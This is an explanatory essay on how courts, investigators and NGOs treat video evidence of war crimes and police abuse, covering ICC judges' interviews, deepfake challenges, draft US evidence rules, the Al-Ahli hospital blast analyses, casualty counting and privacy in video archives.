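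In the 2025 judgment against Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona, from the Central African Republic, the judges held that they could not attribute Facebook messages to an account's owner without further proof that the owner had sent them. The same reasoning would apply to uploads. If a search finds a video of a beating on a soldier's page, the page alone doesn't prove that he filmed it, posted it or was there. Someone else may have had his phone, or he may have copied the video from a friend. Investigators would need more evidence, such as his voice behind the camera or a second clip that shows him filming.

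The judges in the Abd-Al-Rahman case declined to rely on a Facebook expert's evidence because a party had questioned him about material it had not properly introduced. A defence team that repeats a search and gets different hits could face the same problem, so it would have to formally submit its results to the court rather than only raise them when questioning the prosecution's analyst.

### National trials over Syria and Ukraine

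National courts have convicted people partly on video. In 2017 the Stockholm District Court sentenced Haisam Omar Sakhanh to life in prison for taking part in the killing of seven captured Syrian government soldiers in 2012. A rebel video showed him among the gunmen. He said he had been carrying out a court's death sentence, but the judges found that too little time had passed between the soldiers' capture and their deaths for a fair trial. The film of the shooting alone was not enough to establish this, so investigators also had to date the capture.

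The best-known trial over Ukraine concerned Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile destroyed in July 2014. In November 2022 the District Court of The Hague convicted three men, in their absence, of murdering the 298 people on board. The judges used photographs and videos to trace a missile launcher's route through eastern Ukraine, but they also relied on phone-mast data and on intercepted phone calls that connected the men to the launcher.

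Other national prosecutors have used pictures and videos from seized phones and USB sticks, according to McDermott and colleagues. This material may never have been online, so a search of public archives could miss it. It has an advantage in court because the police can usually say who had the phone.

In domestic trials for international crimes, defence lawyers much more often dispute what a video can reliably show about the accused's guilt than whether it is genuine. McDermott and colleagues draw this from research by their co-author Anne Hausknecht. This gives archive investigators a reason to spend more effort on linking the accused to the crime, because a verified clip may still not show who gave the order.

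American judges have also approved the use of software to search and review documents in civil litigation. They were deciding whether a company had looked hard enough for what the other side requested. A judge who accepts 75% recall for that purpose has not decided how much weight to give a document the software found, let alone whether an empty search proves that an event did not happen.

### Interviews with twelve ICC judges

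The ICC has issued few final judgments that discuss such footage, so McDermott and colleagues interviewed its judges. Between October 2022 and March 2025, they spoke with 11 sitting judges, out of 18 on the court, and one who had recently retired. The researchers recruited by email and promised anonymity, and two of them coded the transcripts separately before agreeing on the themes. Interviews can show how judges reason but not how they would rule, and the judges who replied may have been more interested in the subject than those who did not.

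The subject was "user-generated evidence", meaning information that people record on personal devices and that ends up in legal proceedings. Ten of the twelve judges gave video as an example. Five valued it as a visual account of the crime as it happened, and four thought it could replace some witnesses. One of these four noted that witnesses are costly to bring to The Hague and often need to move to a new country afterwards. Another judge thought it "dangerous" to rely on one such item as direct evidence and saw corroboration as the main use of this kind of evidence.

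Four judges worried about volume. One gave the example of an organisation that receives 15,000 videos and sends 1,000 to the prosecutor. If the defence asks to see the rest, somebody must request them from the organisation, because the prosecutor doesn't have them. McDermott and colleagues add that the prosecutor might refuse a collection that others had already filtered, because of the duty to examine evidence on both sides, though it may be impossible to examine everything. A machine search creates the same problem on a larger scale, since the software filters the collection before any lawyer sees it.

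The same judge foresaw the defence arguing that it lacked the resources to go through all the videos. The parties would then have to select videos by their descriptions, which the judge thought would require properly trained technicians. Archives now get such descriptions from vision-language models, and the Bangladesh team found that a prompt could make a model describe a "protester" as a "rioter". A defence lawyer who searches those descriptions for unarmed men will miss any the model has wrongly described as armed.

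Judges also had practical complaints. One suggested playing only the relevant parts of long videos to save court time. Another said that judges cannot view evidence across several screens in the courtroom, which makes it hard to examine a video closely. An investigator who has aligned six recordings of a shooting could therefore help judges by showing all six in a single picture.

The judges were mostly concerned about the bias of the person filming. One would first ask who the source is and whether he has an obvious bias, like a journalist who has written two thousand articles against one side. If the source is unknown, another would look at the metadata and work out where the camera must have been. Only a few judges raised other kinds of bias. One said that judges should examine violent footage technically before letting it move them. The same judge wanted the court to adjust its expectations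 to each conflict, because nearly everyone in Ukraine has a smartphone, while many people in Sudan lack electricity. The adjustment should cover software as well, because a detector may find less in Sudan than in Ukraine even where people did film.

Faster searching doesn't help with crimes that nobody filmed. McDermott and colleagues note that cameras mostly catch low-ranking perpetrators in public places, so a court that relies on video may neglect commanders, as well as sexual violence and torture in detention.

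### Why the judges were not alarmed by AI

Nine of the twelve judges had already heard the term "deepfake", which usually means AI-generated video, images or sound. Several expected to encounter one, and one called the ICC a "prime target". Still, they did not think AI fundamentally threatened the use of video evidence in future trials.

The judges' confidence came partly from the standard of proof. "It's not about all doubt, it's about reasonable doubt," one said, and a lawyer could not get a video excluded just by calling it a deepfake. They also relied on the parties, because lawyers have a professional duty not to submit what they know to be fake, and the other side has every reason to challenge a doubtful item. If the parties dispute whether an item is fake, the judge decides. "If it is, I throw it out," said one, who thought the matter simple. Judges already assess whether witnesses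 are lying, so many of them saw this as a familiar problem. Only one of the twelve wanted new admissibility rules, although many asked for training.

Views differ on who should have to prove that a video is authentic, and when. One view puts the burden on the party that relies on the video. Another would require technical proof only once there is doubt, because authenticating hundreds of undisputed videos would waste the court's time. The second rule is sensible when the defence is well funded, but a small defence team may leave a video unchallenged because it has nobody to examine it.

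The interviews ended in March 2025, and video generators have become far better since. One judge had not thought about deepfakes until reading the interview consent form. The interviewers then reassured the judge that a convincing fake of the kind of video seen in these trials would be rather difficult to make, especially if experts examined it. The judge agreed, so at least one judge's lack of concern came partly from the interviewers.

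### How well people tell real video from fake

Judges may not be able to tell whether a video is authentic just by watching it. In an experiment described in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), three legal scholars asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, whether each of 28 images, videos, audio clips and texts was authentic or AI-generated. Overall, the participants did slightly worse than chance, scoring at chance on images and audio and below it on video and text.

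Participants too often accepted fake images and audio as genuine but too often dismissed genuine video as fake, a distinction that matters for archives. Legal training made no difference. Participants were most confident about the type of material they judged least accurately.

Having several judges decide together doesn't solve this, because voting improves a group's accuracy only if its members do better than chance. Trials at the ICC have three judges. If each were right about a video 45% of the time, for example, and they judged independently, the majority would be right only about 43% of the time.

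However, the participants had to classify items without the witness, geolocation expert, metadata and comparable footage that the Al Hassan judges had. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against judging by eye but weak evidence against that chamber's method. It is also relevant to the judge's view that the matter is simple, because throwing out the fakes and keeping the rest works only if outside evidence shows which are which. Detectors can't make the decision either, since the best team's detector in the SAFE challenge wrongly flagged 18% of genuine videos that had undergone ordinary processing.

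### When the accused says real footage is fake

People who know that convincing fakes exist may doubt genuine recordings, and a guilty person can exploit that doubt. Legal scholars call this advantage the liar's dividend. For example, a commander filmed beside a mass grave need not prove that the film is fake if he can make the judges unsure whether it is real.

So far judges have mostly asked for reasons to doubt an image. In *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, Russia objected to a photograph because two versions were in circulation. The European Court of Human Rights accepted an explanation of why there were two. In its 2022 decision, it found that Russia had otherwise pointed only to signs of "potential" fakery, which fell well short of showing that anyone had fabricated the picture. Archives hold multiple versions of almost everything that spreads online, so an investigator should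 be ready to explain the differences between copies before a defence lawyer presents them as proof of tampering.

In Canada, the Ontario court that decided *R. v. Medow* (2025) accepted that technology for manipulating video exists and is improving, but rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated. The Canadian Judicial Council has since published guidance for judges. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) summarises it. Under this non-binding guidance, judges should not accept a claim of fakery just because fakes are possible, or dismiss it without consideration, but should decide based on the rest of the evidence.

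In a survey of US federal judges, only 15 out of 931 (1.6%) had faced a challenge over deepfake evidence, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026). That figure can't include fakes that nobody noticed. Partly because of the survey, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, decided in May 2026 not to propose a rule on deepfakes for now, but it is keeping a draft, Rule 901(c), ready in case one becomes necessary.

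Under the draft, a party that calls a video an AI fabrication would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. Only then would the party offering the video have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than the ordinary one. In the case of the market strike filmed in the spring, the challenge would fail if the pilot's lawyer said only that anyone can generate an explosion. If the lawyer showed that the first account to post the clip regularly posts generated scenes, and that a later satellite image shows the roof intact, the prosecution would have to meet the higher standard. Testimony from a witness who recognises the market would not normally be enough, because a fake can be made from a real picture of it.

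Wang and colleagues propose that a party challenging a video should have to identify a specific reason for suspicion, after which the party offering it must prove it is authentic. Courts would routinely consider technical screening, provenance, chain of custody and expert help, without treating any one tool as decisive. A poor defendant could have trouble with the first step, since it may take an expert to find grounds for suspicion. A careless judge could also make that step too easy, for instance by accepting a detector's flag as evidence of fabrication.

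Draft Rule 901(c) does not directly cover a lawyer who suggests that no video can be trusted any more. The committee thinks existing rules deal with this. It cites *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), in which a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defendant after defence counsel argued, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

### An enhanced video in *Puloka*

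Courts also have to judge genuine recordings that have been openly altered with AI. In *State of Washington v. Puloka*, a man charged with murdering three people outside a bar near Seattle argued that he had acted in self-defence. His lawyers offered as evidence a bystander's phone video that a video editor had sharpened with commercial AI software. The King County trial judge excluded the sharpened version in March 2024.

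Washington State admits a new scientific technique only if the relevant experts generally accept it. The judge found that forensic video analysts did not accept this enhancement technique, that its methods were opaque, and that the enhanced video showed what the software predicted, not simply what the camera had recorded.

The ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply equally to a prosecutor who offers a sharpened image of a face, and even more strongly to AI "unmasking". An archive that enhances a clip to help its reviewers should submit the unaltered file to the court and rely on what is visible in it.

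### Proposed federal Rule 707

Puloka's lawyers had a witness who could at least answer questions about the software. Proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence deals with AI output offered without an expert witness. The Advisory Committee's example is a face match presented by a witness who only ran the software and doesn't know how it works. Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on AI, but it doesn't clearly cover this witness.

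The version released for comment in August 2025 would have applied the Rule 702 standards to "machine-generated" evidence of this kind. Most people who commented on the term thought it too broad. Some thought there was no problem yet, but others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, replied that such evidence was already appearing in criminal cases. People also disagreed over whether a court should ever admit AI output without an expert.

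The committee's revised draft uses the term "artificial intelligence" instead. The party offering the output would have to show that the output will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. This would normally require an expert, but in exceptional circumstances other proof could be enough, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The party would also have to give notice beforehand.

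A note attached to the draft lists what judges should consider, including whether the developers validated the system in circumstances like those of the case. This could be hard to show for VFRAME's munition detector, since very few of its test examples came from social media. The list also includes whether someone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators have had access to the system. If nobody can explain how the software reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result unless an expert can show through validation studies that the software is rarely wrong.

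None of this would affect a clip that software merely found, because the video is not a product of artificial intelligence and a witness or expert can authenticate it in the ordinary way. The rule would apply if a party offered the detector's label as proof of what an object in the video is.

Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Advisory Committee decided in May 2026 not to seek another round of comment yet, and that the Standing Committee above it sent the draft back for further study in June. The Advisory Committee planned a symposium for October on whether Rules 707 and 901(c) are needed at all. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the advocacy group Lawyers for Civil Justice asked the committee to consider whether a jury can properly test AI evidence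 at trial when there is no expert to cross-examine. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

For now, American judges apply the general rules of evidence case by case. Visual Evidence Lab's *Video's Day in Court*, based on expert discussions in 2025, found that state and federal courts lack clear and consistent guidelines for storing, presenting or using video evidence of any kind. It recommends long-term storage for video evidence, training for judges, clear instructions for jurors and safeguards for evidence based on AI.

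### The New York protest suits

Thousands of video files can decide a case without any judge ruling on them. In *Sow v. City of New York*, lawyers brought a class action over false arrests and excessive force by police at the city's 2020 racial justice protests. It covered 1,380 plaintiffs across the five boroughs, according to SITU Research's *Sow, et al. v. City of New York, et al*. The lawyers had more than 6,000 videos from officers' body cameras, protesters' phones and police helicopters, showing hundreds of hours of policing.

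The plaintiffs' lawyers hired SITU, the practice that had mapped the Maidan footage, to find key instances of misconduct and help establish the class action. NBC New York's *Analysis of 6,000 police videos set table for historic settlement* reports that SITU's researchers developed software that works out where each clip was filmed. Location is particularly useful in a class action because the lawyers need to show that many people suffered the same treatment. Videos of similar baton blows in several boroughs suggest a common practice rather than one officer's fault.

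SITU also offers Codec, a tool for managing, analysing and presenting video evidence (SITU Research's *Codec, a collaborative tool for managing video evidence*). Such software organises footage the lawyers already have. If it places a clip on the wrong street corner, someone who knows the street can see the mistake, but it is much harder to notice that a detector has missed a clip.

In July 2023, the city agreed to pay more than $13 million (SITU Research, *Protesters win record $13 million-plus settlement*, 2023). Divided equally among 1,380 plaintiffs, $13 million would be about $9,400 each. Democracy Now! described the settlement as the latest in a series of legal victories for protesters that used SITU's tool. In March 2023, the city had agreed to pay about $21,000 each to more than 300 people whom police had surrounded and arrested in Mott Haven, in the Bronx.

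The *Sow* settlement is encouraging for small legal teams with large video collections, although it is impossible to say how much of the money was due to the software, because the footage was strong evidence. In one body-camera recording, police announce that everyone is under arrest and order someone to turn off a camera. Because the city settled, no judge decided whether the software's locations were accurate enough to serve as evidence. The settlement also imposed no reforms on the police.

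## Using search results in public reports

Many findings from video archives appear in reports and news stories but never come before a court. No judge rules on the evidence before publication, and the accused have no right to see it first. Investigators choose their own standard of proof, whereas a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A mistake can spread worldwide within minutes, and the correction usually reaches fewer people because those who saw only a phone alert have no reason to return to the story.

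After an explosion at Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza on 17 October 2023, the New York Times homepage carried the headline "Israeli Strike Kills Hundreds in Hospital, Palestinian Officials Say" at 2:09 p.m. New York time, according to Nieman Lab's *The New York Times offers a limited mea culpa* (2023). By 4:01 p.m. editors had removed the words "Israeli Strike" and added Israel's claim that a misfired Palestinian rocket was the cause. Michigan Public (2023) reported that coverage of the blast was said to have helped inspire protests across the Middle East, which disrupted some of President Biden's diplomacy. Six days after the explosion, the paper's editors acknowledged that the early versions had relied too heavily on claims by Hamas, which governs Gaza. Their 308-word note did not link to the articles in question.

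Investigators can partly make up for the lack of an opposing side by sending questions to the accused before they publish. Human Rights Watch (2023) sent questions about the explosion to Gaza's interior ministry and got a reply from a Hamas official the day before its report came out. It published his answers and listed the questions he did not answer.

### What a count of hits can support

Suppose that a search for cluster bombs returns 2,000 hits. Each step after that lowers the number:

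| Stage | Number | What a report can say |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 2,000 | Nothing about attacks |
| Hits that reviewers confirm | 150 | 150 files show a cluster bomb |
| Separate recordings, after removing copies | 90 | 90 recordings show a cluster bomb |
| Recordings with a verified place and date | 70 | At least 70 verified videos |
| Attacks that those 70 recordings show | 12 | At least 12 attacks |

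The last number is so much smaller because 31 people filmed the same strike on a market. Many other attacks may not appear in any video the search found. Such large differences are common. For example, Amnesty International verified 60 videos of three attacks, according to Common Dreams.

Counting videos can also understate the number of attacks. The Israeli military posted clips of its air strikes on social media, often with five or more strikes in one video, according to Airwars' *The Use of Explosive Weapons in Videos and Images*. Airwars is a British organisation that records civilian deaths from air strikes and other explosive weapons.

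The words "at least" allow for attacks that the search missed, but not for mistakes among those it found. If each of the 12 attacks has a 95% chance of being right, and errors are independent, there is only a 54% chance that all 12 are right and a 98% chance that at least 10 are. The investigators could publish "at least 10 attacks", or do more work on the two weakest cases.

Percentages are riskier to report than minimum counts. Airwars and the broadcaster Sky News looked at 1,219 strikes in the Israeli footage, located 70 of them and matched 17 to known incidents of civilian harm, according to Nieman Lab. Dividing 17 by 1,219 gives 1.4%, which would suggest that the strikes rarely harmed civilians, but the investigators could not locate 1,149 of them. Dividing by 70 gives 24%, which is also unreliable because Airwars favoured clips with distinctive features, such as the domes of a mosque,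 and for part of the work started from known incidents of civilian harm and looked for matching footage.

A report can soundly conclude that at least 17 of the strikes reportedly harmed civilians. Airwars counted at least 448 civilians reportedly killed in those strikes. Even this minimum depends on Airwars' convention of treating the dead as civilians unless a source suggests otherwise (*Methodology note*, 2023).

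A report also has to define what it counts. Human Rights Activists in Iran (HRA) documented 6,324 incidents comprising 12,798 attacks during the American and Israeli campaign from 28 February to 8 April 2026, according to HRANA's *Between Missiles and Repression*. Confusing incidents with attacks would double or halve the total. About 4,900 of the incidents harmed civilians or damaged civilian property. For the first 24 of those 40 days, Airwars' *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (2026) gives a minimum of 130 incidents. The shorter period can't explain most of that gap. Much of the rest is probably because HRA counts damaged buildings as well as casualties and has contacts inside Iran.

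Minimums from different places are not comparable if the archive or the software covers those places unevenly.

### The explosion at Al-Ahli hospital

The blast hit the hospital's grounds, where many people were sheltering from Israeli air strikes. Gaza's health ministry reported 471 deaths and blamed Israel. Israel blamed a failed rocket launch by Islamic Jihad, a Palestinian armed group, which denied responsibility. Several skilled teams then studied much the same videos, photographs and satellite images, but could not examine the crater themselves.

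False evidence was already circulating. Israel's official account on X posted a video of the supposed rocket and removed it after a journalist pointed out that its timestamp was well after the blast (Michigan Public, 2023). Another popular video was from 2022.

The most influential footage, an Al Jazeera livestream, was genuine. It showed a projectile that seemed to veer, break apart and throw off sparks seconds before the hospital exploded. The Associated Press (AP) relied heavily on it in an analysis on 21 October, after half a dozen experts said that fragments of this rocket had most likely hit the hospital. Hours later, an analyst on X pointed to a livestream from Bat Yam, an Israeli town 62 kilometres from the hospital. According to Biesecker's *New AP analysis of last month’s deadly Gaza hospital explosion*, this second view put the projectile much farther from the hospital and showed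 that it came from Israel.

A single camera records the direction of a light in the night sky but not its distance. With two cameras in known positions, an analyst can draw a line from each towards the light and locate the object where the lines cross. Forensic Architecture's *Israeli Disinformation* does this frame by frame in a 3D model and places the mid-air explosion 5 kilometres up and 5.7 kilometres from the hospital. The explosion at the hospital came eight seconds later, so a fragment would have had to average more than 700 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound, to get there in time. Falling freely from that height would take about 31 seconds.

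Specialists still interpreted the clip differently. Justin Bronk of the British defence think tank RUSI saw a rocket motor whose sudden change of course was consistent with a failed control surface (RUSI's *A barrage and a midair explosion* (2023)). A German missile expert consulted by CNN thought it matched an Israeli interceptor. Estimates of the explosion's distance from the hospital also varied, and The New York Times put it at only about two miles, according to The Daily Beast. Even so, The New York Times, CNN, the AP and Forensic Architecture all concluded that this projectile probably did not cause the blast.

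Investigators disagreed about what caused the Gaza hospital blast. The AP and CNN stopped relying on a key video but still concluded that a stray Palestinian rocket was the likely cause. The AP's remaining evidence included videos of a barrage heading towards the hospital, a large fireball and damage too light for an Israeli air strike. Xiong, Melwani and colleagues also wrote in CNN's *Revisiting a key video used to assess the Gaza hospital blast* that no footage shows a rocket hitting the hospital and that a definitive conclusion would need access to the site.

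Forensic Architecture disputes the usual explanation of the fireball, that a failed rocket came down full of fuel. It tracked all seventeen visible rockets in the barrage and found that each had stopped burning in flight, about 4 kilometres west of the hospital. This serious objection applies only to the rockets in view, and the AP counted "at least" seventeen. Forensic Architecture calls the cause inconclusive.

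Agreement among governments is weaker confirmation than it seems. JURIST's *Suspicions Shroud Al-Ahli Hospital Blast Probes* (2023) reports that the United States based its assessment on open-source information as well as intercepts and overhead images, so its evidence partly overlapped with the newsrooms'.

The evidence against a large air-dropped bomb is much stronger than the evidence about who fired the munition. Human Rights Watch measured a crater about 90 centimetres long and at most 40 centimetres deep, and a recording made 160 metres away captured the sound of a munition with a motor. Fragments of the munition might show who fired it. A witness told the organisation that interior ministry staff had collected them all, while a Hamas official said the missile had "dissolved like salt in the water".

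None of these failures depended on AI. Machine search might have found the Bat Yam livestream sooner, but it could not have found fragments that someone had removed. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes* argued in September 2026 that the episode raised a fundamental problem for the field's credibility, because readers may have believed that visual investigations were incontrovertible.

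### Stating uncertainty and correcting errors

Human Rights Watch dealt with the uncertainty by judging each part of the claim separately. It called the munition an "apparent" rocket of a kind that Palestinian groups commonly use, considered a large air-dropped bomb highly unlikely, and said that further investigation was needed to determine who fired it. It also listed evidence it lacked, including munition fragments, medical records and unpublished videos.

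Airwars grades each incident instead. In Gaza, its grades for civilian harm work roughly as follows:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | A force has accepted responsibility for the harm |
| Fair | Two or more sources report it, and at least one mentions who was responsible |
| Weak | Too few sources corroborate the harm or the likely attacker |
| Contested | Sources blame different sides, or the evidence is inconclusive |
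| Discounted | Later information undermines the original claim |

Grades let a reader sort thousands of incidents, but they mostly measure how much sources agree. A force can make an incident "contested" by blaming its enemy, however weak its case. Airwars grades Al-Ahli as contested although it notes that most investigations pointed to a Palestinian rocket, so the grade doesn't mean that the evidence is evenly balanced. Airwars gives a range for the disputed death toll. It identified at least 63 civilians killed and gives 471 as the upper figure.

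Airwars keeps every case open and dates its changes. In October 2025, two years after the explosion, it added an Israeli military post to the Al-Ahli record and noted that the post did not alter its assessment. The AP began its revised analysis by stating which video it had ruled out and that its conclusion was unchanged. Both practices are better than editing a page without notice, because people who relied on the old version can see what they have to change. Archive investigators could also link every published total to its clips, so that if a clip turns out to come from another war, they can see at once whether a claim such as "at least 12 attacks" is still true.

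Showing the evidence also invites corrections. Malachy Browne, who co-founded The New York Times's visual investigations team, told the Reuters Institute that being open about methods sends a signal to people who may have more information. The AP learned about the Bat Yam livestream from an outsider hours after publication, too late for people who had already read the story.

Researchers are still studying how machine learning should fit into such work. *Assembling Certainty* is a project led by David Young of King's College London with Josh Bowsher of the University of Sussex and Airwars. According to King's College London, it examines the ethics of using machine learning to investigate civilian casualties and how far such methods can produce knowledge. In March 2026 King's College London said the project would examine bias, verification and transparency, and offer guidance on how and where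 investigators might use the technology responsibly.

Airwars already separates its work into two stages with very different risks. Researchers first gather every source about an alleged incident. Specialists then estimate the casualties, record who was probably responsible and review the result at least three times, according to Airwars' *Source Library Explanatory Note* (2026). Software that suggests sources in the first stage can waste a researcher's time, but software that filled in the attacker's name in the second could produce a false accusation. The careful second stage slows publication. Airwars had identified more than 15,000 incidents in Gaza but published just over a thousand by January 2026 (CIPS's *Civilian Harm, Accountability, and the Battle for Truth*).

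### Whether to name a suspect

Airwars attributes incidents to armed forces and groups, and for a strike that nobody has admitted, it uses the label "likely" only if at least two sources explicitly blame the same party. A report that names an individual needs much more evidence, because the public can act on a name at once, as strangers did when they harassed men wrongly linked to the Minneapolis shooting.

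There are still good reasons to publish a soldier's name. The authorities who should prosecute him may have given him his orders, and publicity may bring witnesses forward. But investigators can often get much of this benefit by publishing what he did and naming his unit or commander, and giving his own name only to a prosecutor they trust. If they do name him publicly, they should have evidence from outside the software for each step of the identification, and they should give him a chance to reply unless contacting him would endanger a witness.

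Airwars' *Methodology* sets out a policy of naming civilian victims wherever possible, partly because armed forces often deny responsibility. Relatives can ask Airwars to add or remove a photograph.

### Danger to the people in the footage

Tools that can find a policeman in a video archive can also find the protester he was beating. A government with access could search for a face, a voice or a pink shirt, or work out which window somebody filmed from.

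Some governments punish people for passing on information. During the 2026 war, Iranian authorities arrested at least 4,023 people on accusations that included espionage and sharing information about the conflict, according to HRANA. In Gaza, authorities detained two Palestinian journalists who were investigating rocket misfires in August 2022, Human Rights Watch reports. Neither organization says an archive led to the arrests, but an archive could make such people much easier to find.

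Victims can be endangered even without a security breach. Forgione and Mahadinah (2026) warn in *Memorializing IHL violations in the age of AI* that victims' accounts may reach third parties without their consent and expose the victims to retaliation. They add that AI companies are not open enough about how they handle government requests for data, which is another reason to keep sensitive footage off commercial services.

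### Consent, blurring and access

Someone who posts a video on social media has not consented to everything an archive may do with it. If archivists can reach the person who filmed it, they can ask separately about preservation, publication, face search and use in court. They should also explain that they may be unable to get a file back once a prosecutor has it. They can rarely ask the bystanders, and an uploader may be anonymous, in prison or dead. Copying the video before it disappears is still defensible, because an archive can preserve a file without publishing it.

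Forgione and Mahadinah recommend consulting local victims' groups and assessing the effects on human rights before using AI. They also note that courts may exclude evidence obtained by violating someone's privacy, so an archive that is careless about privacy can endanger witnesses and also make its evidence unusable in court.

Blurring faces protects people less than it appears to. If software misses a face in 1% of the roughly 1,200 frames in a 40-second clip, the face remains visible in about 12 frames, and one may be enough for a face search. Clothes, voices and number plates can also identify someone, and if the original is still online, a reverse image search may find it. Airwars automatically blurred its Gaza images for a different reason, to shield viewers from graphic content.

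Blurring also makes footage less useful as evidence. Nobody can check an identification if the face is hidden, and masking the shopfronts behind a witness may remove the landmarks that show where the video was filmed. Archives should therefore publish only the blurred copy, keep the original under restricted access and record how the two differ. A court can then examine the original, but ordinary readers have to take some of the report on trust.

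Closing the archive entirely would stop outsiders from catching mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to publish the clips and reasoning behind each claim, with details that identify witnesses removed. Under this compromise, only approved people could search by face, voice or uploader, and the archive would log their searches. Victims' relatives and defence lawyers need a way to apply for approval, or only the archive's allies will be able to test its findings.

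Since 2026, Airwars has given known researchers early access to its unfinished research through its source library, on condition that they do not share it publicly. Airwars withdraws access from anyone who breaks the rules, but it cannot retrieve copies that person has already made, so an archive has to vet people before it admits them.
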